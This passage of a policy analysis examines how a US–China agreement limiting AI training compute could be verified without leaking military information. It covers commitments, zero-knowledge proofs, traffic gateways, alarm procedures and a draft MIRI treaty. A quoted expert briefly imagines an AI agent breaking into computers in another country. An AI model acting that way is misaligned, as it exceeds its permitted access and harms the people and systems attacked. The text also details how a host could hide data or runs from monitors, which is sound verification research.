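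Silos and mobile launchers are part of a state's means of retaliation, so revealing their locations can expose the state to a disarming attack. Revealing the location of a commercial training cluster is less alarming in this respect because the cluster usually isn't part of those means. The United States and China would still have their nuclear forces after losing a cluster, unless the same buildings also supported military command.

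Monitoring AI compute also differs in who owns the equipment. Governments owned the missiles covered by the Cold War treaties and could order crews to open a roof. Most large data centers belong to companies, which would have to reveal their own secrets and sometimes those of foreign customers. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies, not governments, are leading AI development, and that the technology changes faster than negotiators usually work. A compute threshold may need revision within two years, while a treaty that counted launchers could last 15.

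The most important difference from missiles is that a developer can copy a finished model. Inspectors who found an undeclared missile could still watch its owner destroy it, but nobody can confirm that the last copy of a model is gone. Occasional displays like those under START I could therefore come too late. Seven evenly spaced displays a year would be 52 days apart, so the 49-day run at the illustrative 100-megawatt site could start and finish between two of them. To give useful warning, compute monitoring needs much more recent data, which would also help an attacker choose when to strike.

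## Can equipment report compliance without giving away useful military information?

A monitor could receive fresh data every day without helping an attacker, as long as the data showed only whether the host was complying. The neutron detector in the INF Treaty did something close to this for one type of missile. Daley sets the same requirement for compute monitoring and calls it filterability. The equipment has to separate the compliance result from collateral information, and the host has to be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and released. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see is not enough. Daley concedes that it is still conjecture whether compute monitoring could meet this standard against a hostile state.

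The host must be able to check what the equipment does. Even if a power meter sends out only one word a day, it could store the thousands of readings it takes each second, and an inspector could take them home. If Gellman's sources were right, American technicians hid antennas inside camera relays that Iraq had accepted.

### Sending less information

The simplest way to protect military information is to send less data. A device that reports a site's daily operations to three significant figures can send about 1,000 different values, or about 10 bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) A device that reports only whether the site complied sends at most one bit. If the answer were "no" on 1 percent of days, the average would be only about 0.08 bits, because the monitor would already expect a "yes" on most days. Over a 49-day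 run, the numerical reports could carry 490 bits, while the yes-or-no reports would carry about four at that rate.

This leakage cannot fall to zero, because a test that can catch cheating has to reveal some information. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proves a lower limit on leakage for a different problem, checking whether a person wrote a text. If genuine and false evidence are equally likely, and a test accepts all of the genuine evidence and 5.8 percent of the false, each decision must reveal at least 0.81 bits about where the evidence came from.

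Yes-or-no answers can also reveal more than they seem to if the monitor chooses its own questions. It might ask whether a run was half finished, then whether it was three-quarters finished, and so on. Six answers can distinguish 64 possibilities, enough to identify the day a 49-day run will end. The parties would therefore have to fix the question in advance.

Reports can also be coarse or delayed. A device might report the province a chip is in instead of the building, or a company might report one total for all its sites. A two-week delay would hide whether a cluster had just broken down or moved its work elsewhere.

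A one-way link uses a light source on one side and a sensor on the other, so no signal can travel back. If the link only leads out of the data center, nobody can use it to send in malicious software or a shutdown command. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that some data centers could have no other connection to the outside world and release only minimal statements of compliance. Such a site could not serve customers over the internet, so the idea suits military or research clusters better than commercial ones. The statements would not cover data centers without the special hardware.

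### Records that the host cannot change

A monitor may later need details that the host does not want to send out every day. The host can keep these records in a sealed room and open one only when the monitor challenges it. To stop the host from rewriting the record first, the parties can use a cryptographic commitment:

1. When the work takes place, a device computes a hash of the record, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Almost any change to the record would produce a different hash.
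2. The monitor receives the hash and the host keeps the record.
3. Later, the monitor picks a hash and asks to check the record behind it.
4. A computer in the sealed room computes the hash again. If the two match, the host has not changed the record.

A rival could still guess a very simple record from its hash. If a log contained only the number of active chips, the rival could hash every number up to 100,000 and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. The commitment also doesn't show that a record is accurate. If the host fed the device a false log on the first day, that log will still match its hash a year later.

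### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to a physical object. Their inspectors want to know whether a warhead is genuine, but the host does not want them to learn its design. The inspectors compare it with a reference warhead that they already believe is genuine:

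1. The host secretly loads each neutron detector with a starting count. This is an agreed total minus the number of neutrons that would reach that detector through a genuine warhead.
2. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one they are testing.
3. The host sends a beam of neutrons through both warheads.
4. The inspectors read the final counts.

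Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. Where a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host loads 700, and where it lets 800 through, the host loads 200. The inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about the shape inside. A fake that let 450 neutrons through at the first point would give 1,150. The host could load one set of detectors to suit the fake, but there is a 50 percent chance the inspectors would put that set behind the reference warhead and notice. Over five rounds, the chance of catching the host rises to 97 percent.

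In a data center, a host could send cryptographic commitments to its chip logs and then prove mathematically that the total computation recorded in them was below the threshold, without revealing any log. The proof would be reliable only if the logs were accurate and complete.

Proving that a whole training run happened as the developer described would be much harder. Ideally, a monitor would need far less time to check a claim than the developer took to do the work. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to known limits on such shortcuts for computations that consult an outside source, even when privacy is not a concern. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper about rival states, looks for methods that engineers could quickly add to existing data centers. The system it describes relies on repeated computation, cross-checks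 and physical monitoring, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they become viable".

A related technique, secure multi-party computation, lets two parties calculate a result from their combined secrets while each learns only the result. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. According to *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, the extra computing and communication can make this impractical. The post proposes using a trusted AI model in a trusted box instead, but two hostile governments would first have to agree on a box they both trust.

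### Repeating a sample of the work

A monitor can test the host's records by repeating some of the declared work on a small trusted cluster, which both sides have inspected and guard together. If the host has falsified a share p of its records, then

chance that k random checks find a false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that misreported 0.1 percent of its records. That chance does not depend on the size of the data center.

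Repeating the declared work shows that it was real, but the chips may have done other work. Baker and colleagues would therefore also compare the declared work with the total the monitor estimates from physical sensors. They note that a host might design code or data to pass a partial re-run, and that researchers still need tests to catch this. They add that the trusted clusters and tamper-proof server enclosures also need development.

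### The Oxford scheme

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines several of these methods. Hardware in each country's data centers would produce commitments to the code, data and models that the chips use. The two governments would also build, maintain and guard a neutral data center together. When the monitor challenged a commitment, the host would send the encrypted underlying data to the neutral center, and the monitor would supply its own secret tests. Computers there would check the data against the commitment, run the tests and release only the results.

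Two kinds of hardware could produce the commitments. The first is chips with confidential computing, which lets several parties use private data in a calculation and see only the outcome. Some leading AI chips already offer it, and it could spread quickly, but Harack and colleagues want more research on how well it resists extremely sophisticated attacks.

The other option is narrow-purpose hardware, which does one simple job outside the AI chip, such as computing hashes of network traffic. The two sides could make it together in an older chip factory because it does not need the most advanced manufacturing. Leading AI chips are much harder to trust because nobody can inspect one completely without destroying it.

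Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. New features on AI chips would take several years to reach enough data centers, and the full scheme would also take much longer than a few months.

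The neutral data center would be a tempting target for spies because it would receive sensitive material from both countries. If the agreement collapsed, the government that controlled the territory could also seize the center.

For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centers in containers, which the owner could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. This resembles the MX plan for hiding missiles. The approach could work for small clusters, but a site that draws 100 megawatts would be hard to move or hide.

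### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have designed a gateway that would produce commitments without any processor that both sides have to trust. All data entering or leaving a data center would pass through it. For outgoing data, it works as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines them, so neither side controls the result.
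2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the host cannot send a code through the gaps between them.
3. A processor that the monitor trusts computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the monitor.
4. A glass splitter on that link gives the host an identical copy of the light signal. The host computes the hashes itself to confirm that nothing else is leaving.

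The splitter contains no electronics, so neither government has to trust the other's chips. The host and the monitor can each check the other's equipment. This is the most concrete proposal so far for meeting the second part of Daley's requirement, that the host can check what the monitor receives.

The main weakness is in the answers that AI models give to users. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question because of rounding differences in the chips, so a monitor who repeats the work has to tolerate small mismatches. A host could hide a message in those mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, a word or piece of a word. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and software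 that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could lower the rate. A host could also send messages by faking hardware failures, but these would carry only about a thousand bits a day.

The gateway also does not fit the reference agreement very well, because it monitors the edge of the data center. A forbidden training run could finish inside without sending much data out. The design would make it harder to remove the finished model, but the owner could still use it inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps on the network between the chips could help, which they plan to describe in later work. They also assume that guards and inspections rule out any other path for data, such as a hidden radio or signals in the power line.

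### What has anyone built?

Many of the parts exist, but nobody has publicly shown a complete system that works between hostile states.

| Method | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse, delayed or yes-or-no reports | Ordinary software can produce them | Proof that the underlying readings are true |
| One-way links | Commercial products | Agreement on what may cross them |
| Commitments | Standard cryptography | Trusted devices to capture the records |
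| Zero-knowledge proofs | Methods for smaller calculations | A practical way to prove large training runs |
| Confidential computing | Features on some leading AI chips | Evidence that they can resist a state that holds the chips |
| Repeating declared work | The basic technique | Trusted clusters, and tests for work designed to deceive |
| Neutral data center | A proposal | A site, a detailed plan and an agreement to build it |
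| Traffic gateway | A software simulation | A hardware device and tests by expert attackers |

The gateway simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times slower than a typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data center. Cankaya and colleagues point out that others have built packet-cleaning devices that run at full speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

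### One day under the reference agreement

Suppose the illustrative 100-megawatt site, with about 60,000 chips, has declared a run of 10^26 operations. Devices on the internal network and the chips produce one hash a minute, and a jointly guarded cluster of 600 chips repeats samples of the work. The design assumes that all this equipment works, which is still a large assumption.

| Subject | What the other state receives | What stays on site | What an attacker could still infer |
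|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Its address and chip inventory, in advance | Floor plans and wiring | Where to strike, and roughly how much computing would be lost |
| Declared run | Its start date and size, in advance | Code, data and progress | A range of possible finish dates |
| Daily work | One signed answer: compliant or not | Chip logs, network traffic and power readings | Whether reporting has stopped |
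| Commitments | 1,440 hashes, on a fixed schedule | The records behind them | Almost nothing from the hashes alone |
| Sample checks | Pass or fail | Saved copies of the model and the repeated work | Whether the records have failed a check |

Each day the monitor picks ten of the 1,440 minutes at random. The trusted cluster has 1 percent of the site's chips, so if it is equally efficient, it needs 100 minutes to repeat one minute of work and about 17 hours to repeat all ten. If the host gave the whole site to an undeclared run for 5 percent of the time and falsified those records, the monitor would have a 40 percent chance of catching it on the first day and a 97 percent chance within a week. The hidden run would need about 980 days to reach 10^26 operations.

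This would be expensive for the developer. To repeat a particular minute of training, the trusted cluster needs a copy of the model from the start of that minute. If the site saved a 10-terabyte copy every minute, it would have to store about 14 petabytes a day, though it could delete the copies after the checks.

The attacker would know the number of chips but not how efficiently they were working. If the chips could be running at anywhere from 30 to 50 percent of their peak speed, the attacker could place the end of the run only between day 39 and day 65, which is little better than the estimate of 35 to 69 days from outside the fence. Exact progress logs would narrow this to days 49 to 51. The host therefore protects the timing of the run mainly by withholding its progress, and less by hiding the number of chips. In the strike model, the daily answer improves q, the estimate of whether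 the rival is cheating, but adds little to s, the chance that a strike would work.

### What the protections cost

Delay reduces the time available to respond. Suppose that the equipment detects an undeclared run seven days after it begins.

| Delay before the report | Time left in a 49-day run | Time left in a 20-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 days | 13 days |
| 7 days | 35 days | 6 days |
| 14 days | 28 days | None |
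| 30 days | 12 days | None |

Harack and colleagues treat the length of the reporting delay as something governments could negotiate. But if a run proceeds at a steady speed, a two-week-old progress report predicts its finish date almost as well as a new one. The delay mainly hides recent changes, such as a breakdown or a transfer to another cluster. A prompt yes-or-no answer about compliance would often be better, because it still gives warning without revealing the run's progress.

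If chips report only their province, a host could move 30,000 of them to an undeclared building there without changing the reports. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 97 days. Inspectors could count the chips at the declared site, but they would have to go back into the building to do it.

If the hardware that reports compliance were separate from the hardware that can shut chips down, a rival could not use the reporting system to disable them, but it would also lose a quick way to stop a violation. If an alarm on day 7 of a 49-day training run proved correct, the other government would have 42 days for diplomacy or sanctions but could not stop the chips itself.

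Secrecy also makes an alarm harder to resolve. Scher and Thiergart discuss software that would scan requests to AI models for forbidden uses. They warn that checking a flagged request without leaking sensitive information may be difficult. If secret but permitted work set off the alarm, the host would have to reveal the work or leave the suspicion in place.

### Better analysis of the same data

Daley's main objection is that the monitor's analysts can learn to extract more from data that seemed harmless when the host agreed to release it. This strengthens the feedback loop between the host's fear of espionage and the monitor's doubts about compliance. Better analysis may restore some of the monitor's ability to detect cheating, but it also leaves the host less sure what else the data reveals, so the host judges each request for access by the worst possible use. Better monitoring technology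 can therefore make an agreement less likely.

A host might worry about sharing chip telemetry, the routine readings that chips produce as they work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for training in such data. The researchers gathered readings from 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. A monitor could use such a classifier to look for a forbidden run, but a military planner could use the same readings to try to work out which hall was training a model and which was serving customers.

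The objection is weaker for yes-or-no reports, because even a very good AI system cannot extract more information from a message than it contains. Forty-nine daily answers carry at most 49 bits. But a little information can be valuable when combined with other sources. If the reports stopped for six hours and an infrared image showed the cooling plant going cold, a planner would learn that the site had lost power and how long it took to recover. No agreement on equipment could prevent this, since the image would come from the planner's own satellite.

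Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrates a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He does not think this shows that a whole monitoring system can be filtered when it faces a hostile state. He wants the technical body behind an agreement to state what each device can reveal beyond compliance, and to test how much leaks when someone queries the device repeatedly or combines its answers with other data.

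Daley also wants joint tests of ways to cheat, with agreed assumptions and independent replication, so that opponents of an agreement could not treat every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless. He expects such tests to slow the loop but not break it. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI negotiators would have much less time, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises before any treaty exists.

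## What rules and institutions would keep an alarm or a lost signal from causing a crisis?

Even if equipment reports only whether a site is compliant, people have to decide what to do when it reports a violation or reports nothing. Under the reference agreement, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one, but Daley gives no deadlines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer more concrete clauses in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

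The MIRI draft is much stricter than the reference agreement. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. An Executive Council decides by consensus, and a technical body does the daily work. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. The two cases below apply the draft's deadlines to the reference agreement. The events and the other rules are invented for illustration.

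### An alarm that may be false

Suppose the illustrative 100-megawatt site is in China. The jointly guarded cluster repeats one minute of the declared training run and gets a different result. The host may be hiding another job, but a faulty chip or a software update could also explain the mismatch.

| Time | What happens | Who knows | Who decides | Rule that slows escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
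| Hour 0 | A sample check fails | The secretariat's technicians, who come from both countries | The shift leader | Repeat the check before reporting it |
| Hour 2 | The check fails again on other chips | Both governments | The head of the secretariat | Send both governments the same notice, without guessing at the cause |
| By hour 38 | China acknowledges the notice and looks for a fault | Both governments | Chinese officials | Acknowledge within 36 hours, pause the disputed job and keep its records |
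| By day 5 | China explains the mismatch | Both governments and the secretariat | American officials, who accept or reject the explanation | Impose no penalty before the deadline |
| From day 6 | Inspectors enter if the explanation fails | The inspectors, then both governments | The Executive Council | Give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision |

Repeating the check takes less than two hours and could prevent most false alarms. If an accurate record fails one check in 1,000, ten checks a day would produce three or four false alarms a year. If the secretariat reports a failure only when a second, independent check also fails, it should send a false report about once in 270 years. But two checks that share a software bug will fail together, so the repeat should use different chips and separately maintained software.

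Whether the deadlines are short enough depends on the size of the site and the compute threshold. The 100-megawatt site needs 49 days to perform 10^26 operations, so allowing five days for an explanation leaves plenty of time. A one-gigawatt site with the same chips could finish the run in those five days. At the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 operations, the 100-megawatt site would need only about 12 hours, so a run could be over before the host had acknowledged the complaint. The draft therefore has to rely on continuous monitoring to catch a violation in time.

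Pausing the disputed job would give both sides time to investigate. If an hour of chip use is worth $2, stopping 60,000 chips for five days costs about $14 million, a small price for avoiding a confrontation. A rival could raise alarms just to slow down a competitor, so the parties would need to limit the number of pauses and perhaps compensate the owner for false alarms. Scher and colleagues let the technical body pause a monitored run if it shows worrisome capabilities or behavior, but do not require a pause whenever one party complains.

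A more serious weakness of their draft is that a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the consensus of the Executive Council. As long as China and the United States are the Council's only members, each could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the clause is modeled, the accused state has no right to refuse, and the convention's council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. But no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, as Scher notes, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work between rivals.

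If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include military attacks. Daley suggests milder penalties, such as extra inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access. But the accused state could presumably veto the Council's finding too. A party with "credible evidence" of a violation, however, may take Protective Actions without asking the Council first. The draft says force should be a last resort, but it doesn't require parties to try other measures first in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A government that cannot get an inspection approved might decide that this exception applies.

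Automatic steps would reduce this danger. For example, the host could have to accept extra cameras if it missed the 36-hour deadline, and an inspection if it gave no adequate explanation by day 5. The Council would then need consensus to stop a step, not to start one. A technical panel with members from other countries could judge whether the explanation was adequate.

### A signal that stops during a military crisis

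Now suppose an American and a Chinese warship collide in the South China Sea and both governments put forces on alert. On the second night, reports from the same data center stop. A construction crew has cut a cable, but nobody in Washington or Beijing knows this.

| Time | What happens | Who knows | Who decides | Rule that slows escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A scheduled report fails to arrive | The secretariat and the site's operator | The secretariat's duty officer | Call the site on a separate line and read the backup meter |
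| Hour 1 | The operator cannot find the fault | Both governments' liaison officers | The Chinese liaison officer | Announce the outage within an hour, even if the cause is unknown |
| Hour 6 | American leaders hear about the outage and the naval alert in the same briefing | The White House and the Pentagon | The president | Treat the outage as a fault until an agreed grace period ends |
| Hour 24 | Infrared images show that the cooling plant is still running | American analysts | Chinese officials | Repair the link or reduce the site's power |
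| Hour 59 | The grace period ends | Both governments | Chinese officials | Shut down the cluster or admit inspectors |

Technicians can explain the outage, but the people who may order an attack are following a naval crisis thousands of kilometers away. Early notice gives American leaders an innocent explanation before their own analysts suggest a worse one. It also shows that the Chinese government knows about the problem and is working on it. The host could give notice of planned maintenance days ahead. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, but has no similar rule for monitoring outages.

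The length of the grace period should depend on how much computing the site could do while nobody was watching. If the parties allow 5 percent of a 10^26-operation run, the 100-megawatt site gets about 59 hours and a one-gigawatt site gets about six. The limit should apply to the total outage time during a run, because a host could otherwise complete a forbidden job in a series of short gaps.

A backup power meter would make many outages much less alarming. If it showed the site drawing almost no power, American officials would know that the chips could not be training a model. If it showed full power, they could at least calculate how much computing the host might have done. The meter would need its own battery and communications link, since a backup that used the main cable would fail with it.

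The host might also cut the link deliberately because it feared an attack. An AI agreement could let the host suspend access only if it also shut down the cluster. START I allowed a similar suspension for a party that was dispersing its missiles. The MIRI draft has a similar shutdown rule for normal times. If the technical body cannot verify what chips are doing, the owner has to power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods have to confirm that they stay off.

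This rule helps because a rival can confirm that a cluster is off more easily than it can confirm that the cluster's work is innocent. But a host that also uses the cluster for military intelligence would be least willing to switch it off during a military crisis. The rule would work much better if the parties had already moved military work to other chips.

### Who should hold the data?

In both cases, the secretariat sees the problem before either government does. Other arrangements are possible:

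| Who holds the data | Speed | Leakage | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state | Immediate | High, because the same government plans military attacks | Each state trusts its own analysts but not its rival's |
| A joint secretariat | Hours, if staff from both countries work every shift | Moderate, and lower if the raw records stay at the site | Staff can check each other, but either government can recall its own |
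| An international body | Often slower, especially if member states have to vote | Moderate, because more people have access | Third countries are more likely to believe its findings, but the major powers may doubt its staff |

An international body could operate many sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide, according to the MIRI commentary. An international body would also have more credibility with other governments than a joint secretariat, which would matter if the parties wanted support for sanctions.

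Scher and colleagues combine a central technical body with state control of the data. The body must pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments and may not "filter or withhold information". Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on doing their own analysis. Inspectors, by contrast, may report to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement. The data passed to the two governments would include a register of each cluster's location, chips and connections, updated at least every 90 days. Any other country that joined would therefore be giving both governments these details about its own clusters.

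A joint secretariat that keeps the raw records at the site seems better for the reference agreement. Both governments would receive the same daily answer at the same time and see more only after a confirmed alarm. This would sacrifice some speed and detail. Each government could still use its own satellites and spies.

### Promises about spying and attack

The MIRI draft borrows the 1972 missile agreements' ban on interfering with national technical means or deliberately concealing activities from them. Scher notes that later treaties, up to New START, also banned interference. The rule is reasonably clear for satellites, but the draft's definition of national technical means includes "cyber" capabilities. Read literally, the ban could prevent a host from removing an intruder from its network if the intruder was collecting evidence about compliance. The draft protects only methods that are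 consistent with international law, but states disagree about which cyber operations are lawful.

During a crisis, a host cannot tell whether a hacker wants to read its logs or sabotage the cluster. A safer rule would therefore protect satellites and agreed monitoring devices but leave hosts free to expel hackers.

The parties could also promise not to use monitoring data for military planning, but this would be very hard to verify. An analyst who has read an inspector's report can put a building it describes on a target list and cite a satellite image as the source. The secretariat could log who opened each file but not what that person did with the information. To check properly, foreign inspectors would have to examine a rival's war plans, which no major power is likely to allow.

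The ban could still be worth having because it would give officials a reason to refuse improper requests and make misuse more politically damaging if a whistleblower exposed it. Intelligence services already follow a similar custom that bars an agency from passing on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. But a host would be better protected by keeping sensitive data out of the reports.

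The MIRI draft contains no ban on military use of monitoring data. Such a ban would fit poorly with the rest of the draft, because a government that takes Protective Actions has to identify the AI activities and assets it is targeting, and the monitoring data would be an obvious source. The draft also contains no promise to leave declared data centers alone. It allows cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes against forbidden projects, and parties are asked not to treat "measured" actions as provocations or to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty set limits on the use of force. But a nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept the bombing of its data center because the attack counts as measured under a treaty.

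A promise not to attack declared data centers, like the one between India and Pakistan for nuclear sites, would reward states for declaring them. The promise would have to cover sabotage and remote shutdown as well as bombs. If a state's army moved its command software into a declared data center, the promise would shield a military target. The parties could limit the promise to sites without military work, but somebody would have to check that those sites had none.

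The other difficult case is a forbidden training run at a declared site. A false alarm could remove the protection if the promise lapsed as soon as one government believed it had detected a violation, but a promise that never lapsed would let a violator finish its model safely. As a compromise, protection could end only after a joint technical finding and several days' notice. This delay would slow an attack but also give a violator more time, so the compromise would work only if the host had to pause the run while protection lasted.

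### Should states gather their chips in a few places?

The MIRI draft requires each country to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and bring it into a monitored facility within 120 days. Inspectors should be able to reach the facility from an international airport within, for example, 12 hours. If the chips are in too many places to monitor, the technical body can ask the country to move them into fewer locations. Large data centers can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owners of many smaller clusters would have to move their chips and use them remotely.

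Scher and colleagues have good reasons for proposing to gather chips together. Current chips lack the security features a foreign government would need to monitor them reliably from a distance, and developing those features might take two to five years. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s, but detection becomes uncertain at 1,000 and very difficult below 100. Gathering chips also makes it easier to see whether any are missing.

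Concentrating chips at fewer sites makes them easier to inspect but also easier to attack. If a country spreads 600,000 chips across 600 sites, the 20 challenge inspections the draft allows each year could cover only one site in 30. If it gathers them at ten sites, inspectors could visit each site twice a year, but an attacker could also reach all the chips with ten successful strikes. Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as partly an advantage, because the ability to disable the chips would discourage a government from attempting a breakout.

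The largest sites are already well known, so the draft would add little to what an attacker knows about them. Its larger effect would be to eliminate small clusters that might have survived an attack. A country worried about a surprise strike would have good reason to hide some of these clusters, which the draft tries to prevent. Concentrating chips is therefore a poor first step between governments that expect to fight. Once remote monitoring works well enough, the parties could let owners spread their chips out again.

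*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large data centers far from cities, but the MIRI draft does not require it. Scher and colleagues argue that a data center could probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings, and that many are already near cities. The first reason is persuasive if the owner or inspectors switch the chips off, but less so if a missile hits the building. The second is mainly practical, since no country could move its largest sites within 120 days. The draft's commentary acknowledges that parties to other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities.

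### How much assurance is enough?

Rules for handling an alarm need a standard of proof. Daley takes up an argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification that, even with better instruments, people still have to judge when verification is "adequate". Scientists can estimate how often a method misses violations or raises false alarms, but politicians have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and their rivals at home may exploit the uncertainty.

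A political demand for more certainty can lead to more intrusive monitoring. In the earlier example, ten checks a day gave a 97 percent chance of catching the host within a week. A legislator who insists on 99.9 percent would need 19 or 20 checks a day, so the host would have to release almost twice as many copies of its model to the trusted cluster. The host might refuse because of the added security risk, and opponents could then call the agreement unverifiable. Daley warns that some technical objections will expose real defects, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement.

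The parties therefore need to agree, before an alarm occurs, on how large a hidden training run the monitors must be able to detect, how likely detection must be and how quickly it must come. They also need a rule for counting a run that a developer has divided among several companies or countries. If they leave these questions until a crisis, each government will choose the standard that supports its own position.

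Joint technical trials could make such arguments less speculative. The main precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that developed methods for verifying the nuclear test ban. Its government-appointed specialists began work in Geneva in 1976. They tested ways to collect and share earthquake data in large trials in 1984 and 1991, and in another that began in 1995.

That history also supports Gallagher's argument. Despite two decades of technical work, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. The group also worked within existing arms-control institutions, as Daley points out, while AI negotiators have few comparable ones.

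Daley wants intelligence agencies, AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to test what proposed systems can detect, what information they leak and how quickly they give warning. The organizers should disclose who pays for each trial and report the uncertainty in the results. For sensitive tests, a panel that has security clearances or is trusted by both sides could publish its conclusions but keep the methods secret.

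Some useful trials could be short. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one honest record in 1,000 fails a check, engineers need about 3,000 checks without a failure. At ten checks a day per site, this would take 300 days at one site or a month at ten. The same trial could include surprise outages to measure how long the right officials in both capitals take to speak to each other. Engineers would learn less from it about deliberate cheating, because testing for that requires expert attackers.

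### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel, which could help them discuss an alarm or a lost signal. Both governments announced the plans after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the next exchange would occur "by November". China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue and said the exchange would occur "in November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

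The two leaders described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump said superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed China agreed. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two leaders would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. On 12 November, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), published by China's state news agency, said the countries were still establishing the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China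 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks had not yet taken place. These accounts all predate the summit, so they cannot show whether the exchange took place or whether anyone raised compute monitoring there. None of them lists monitoring among the planned subjects.

The public plans for the channel also lack detail. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House did not give a starting date, define which incidents would justify using the channel, or specify what information the governments would share. EconoTimes reports that public statements do not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

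Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with accidents and attacks involving AI. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group gives the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

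Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel would probably need technical staff. He thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension if it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful and thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

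Even so, the governments could use the same channel for notices about monitoring outages if they ever agreed to monitor compute. A short message could state which site has stopped reporting, when it stopped and when the next update will come. In the cut-cable example, that notice would have to reach an American duty officer within an hour, at night and during a naval alert, so both governments would need trained staff on duty at all times.
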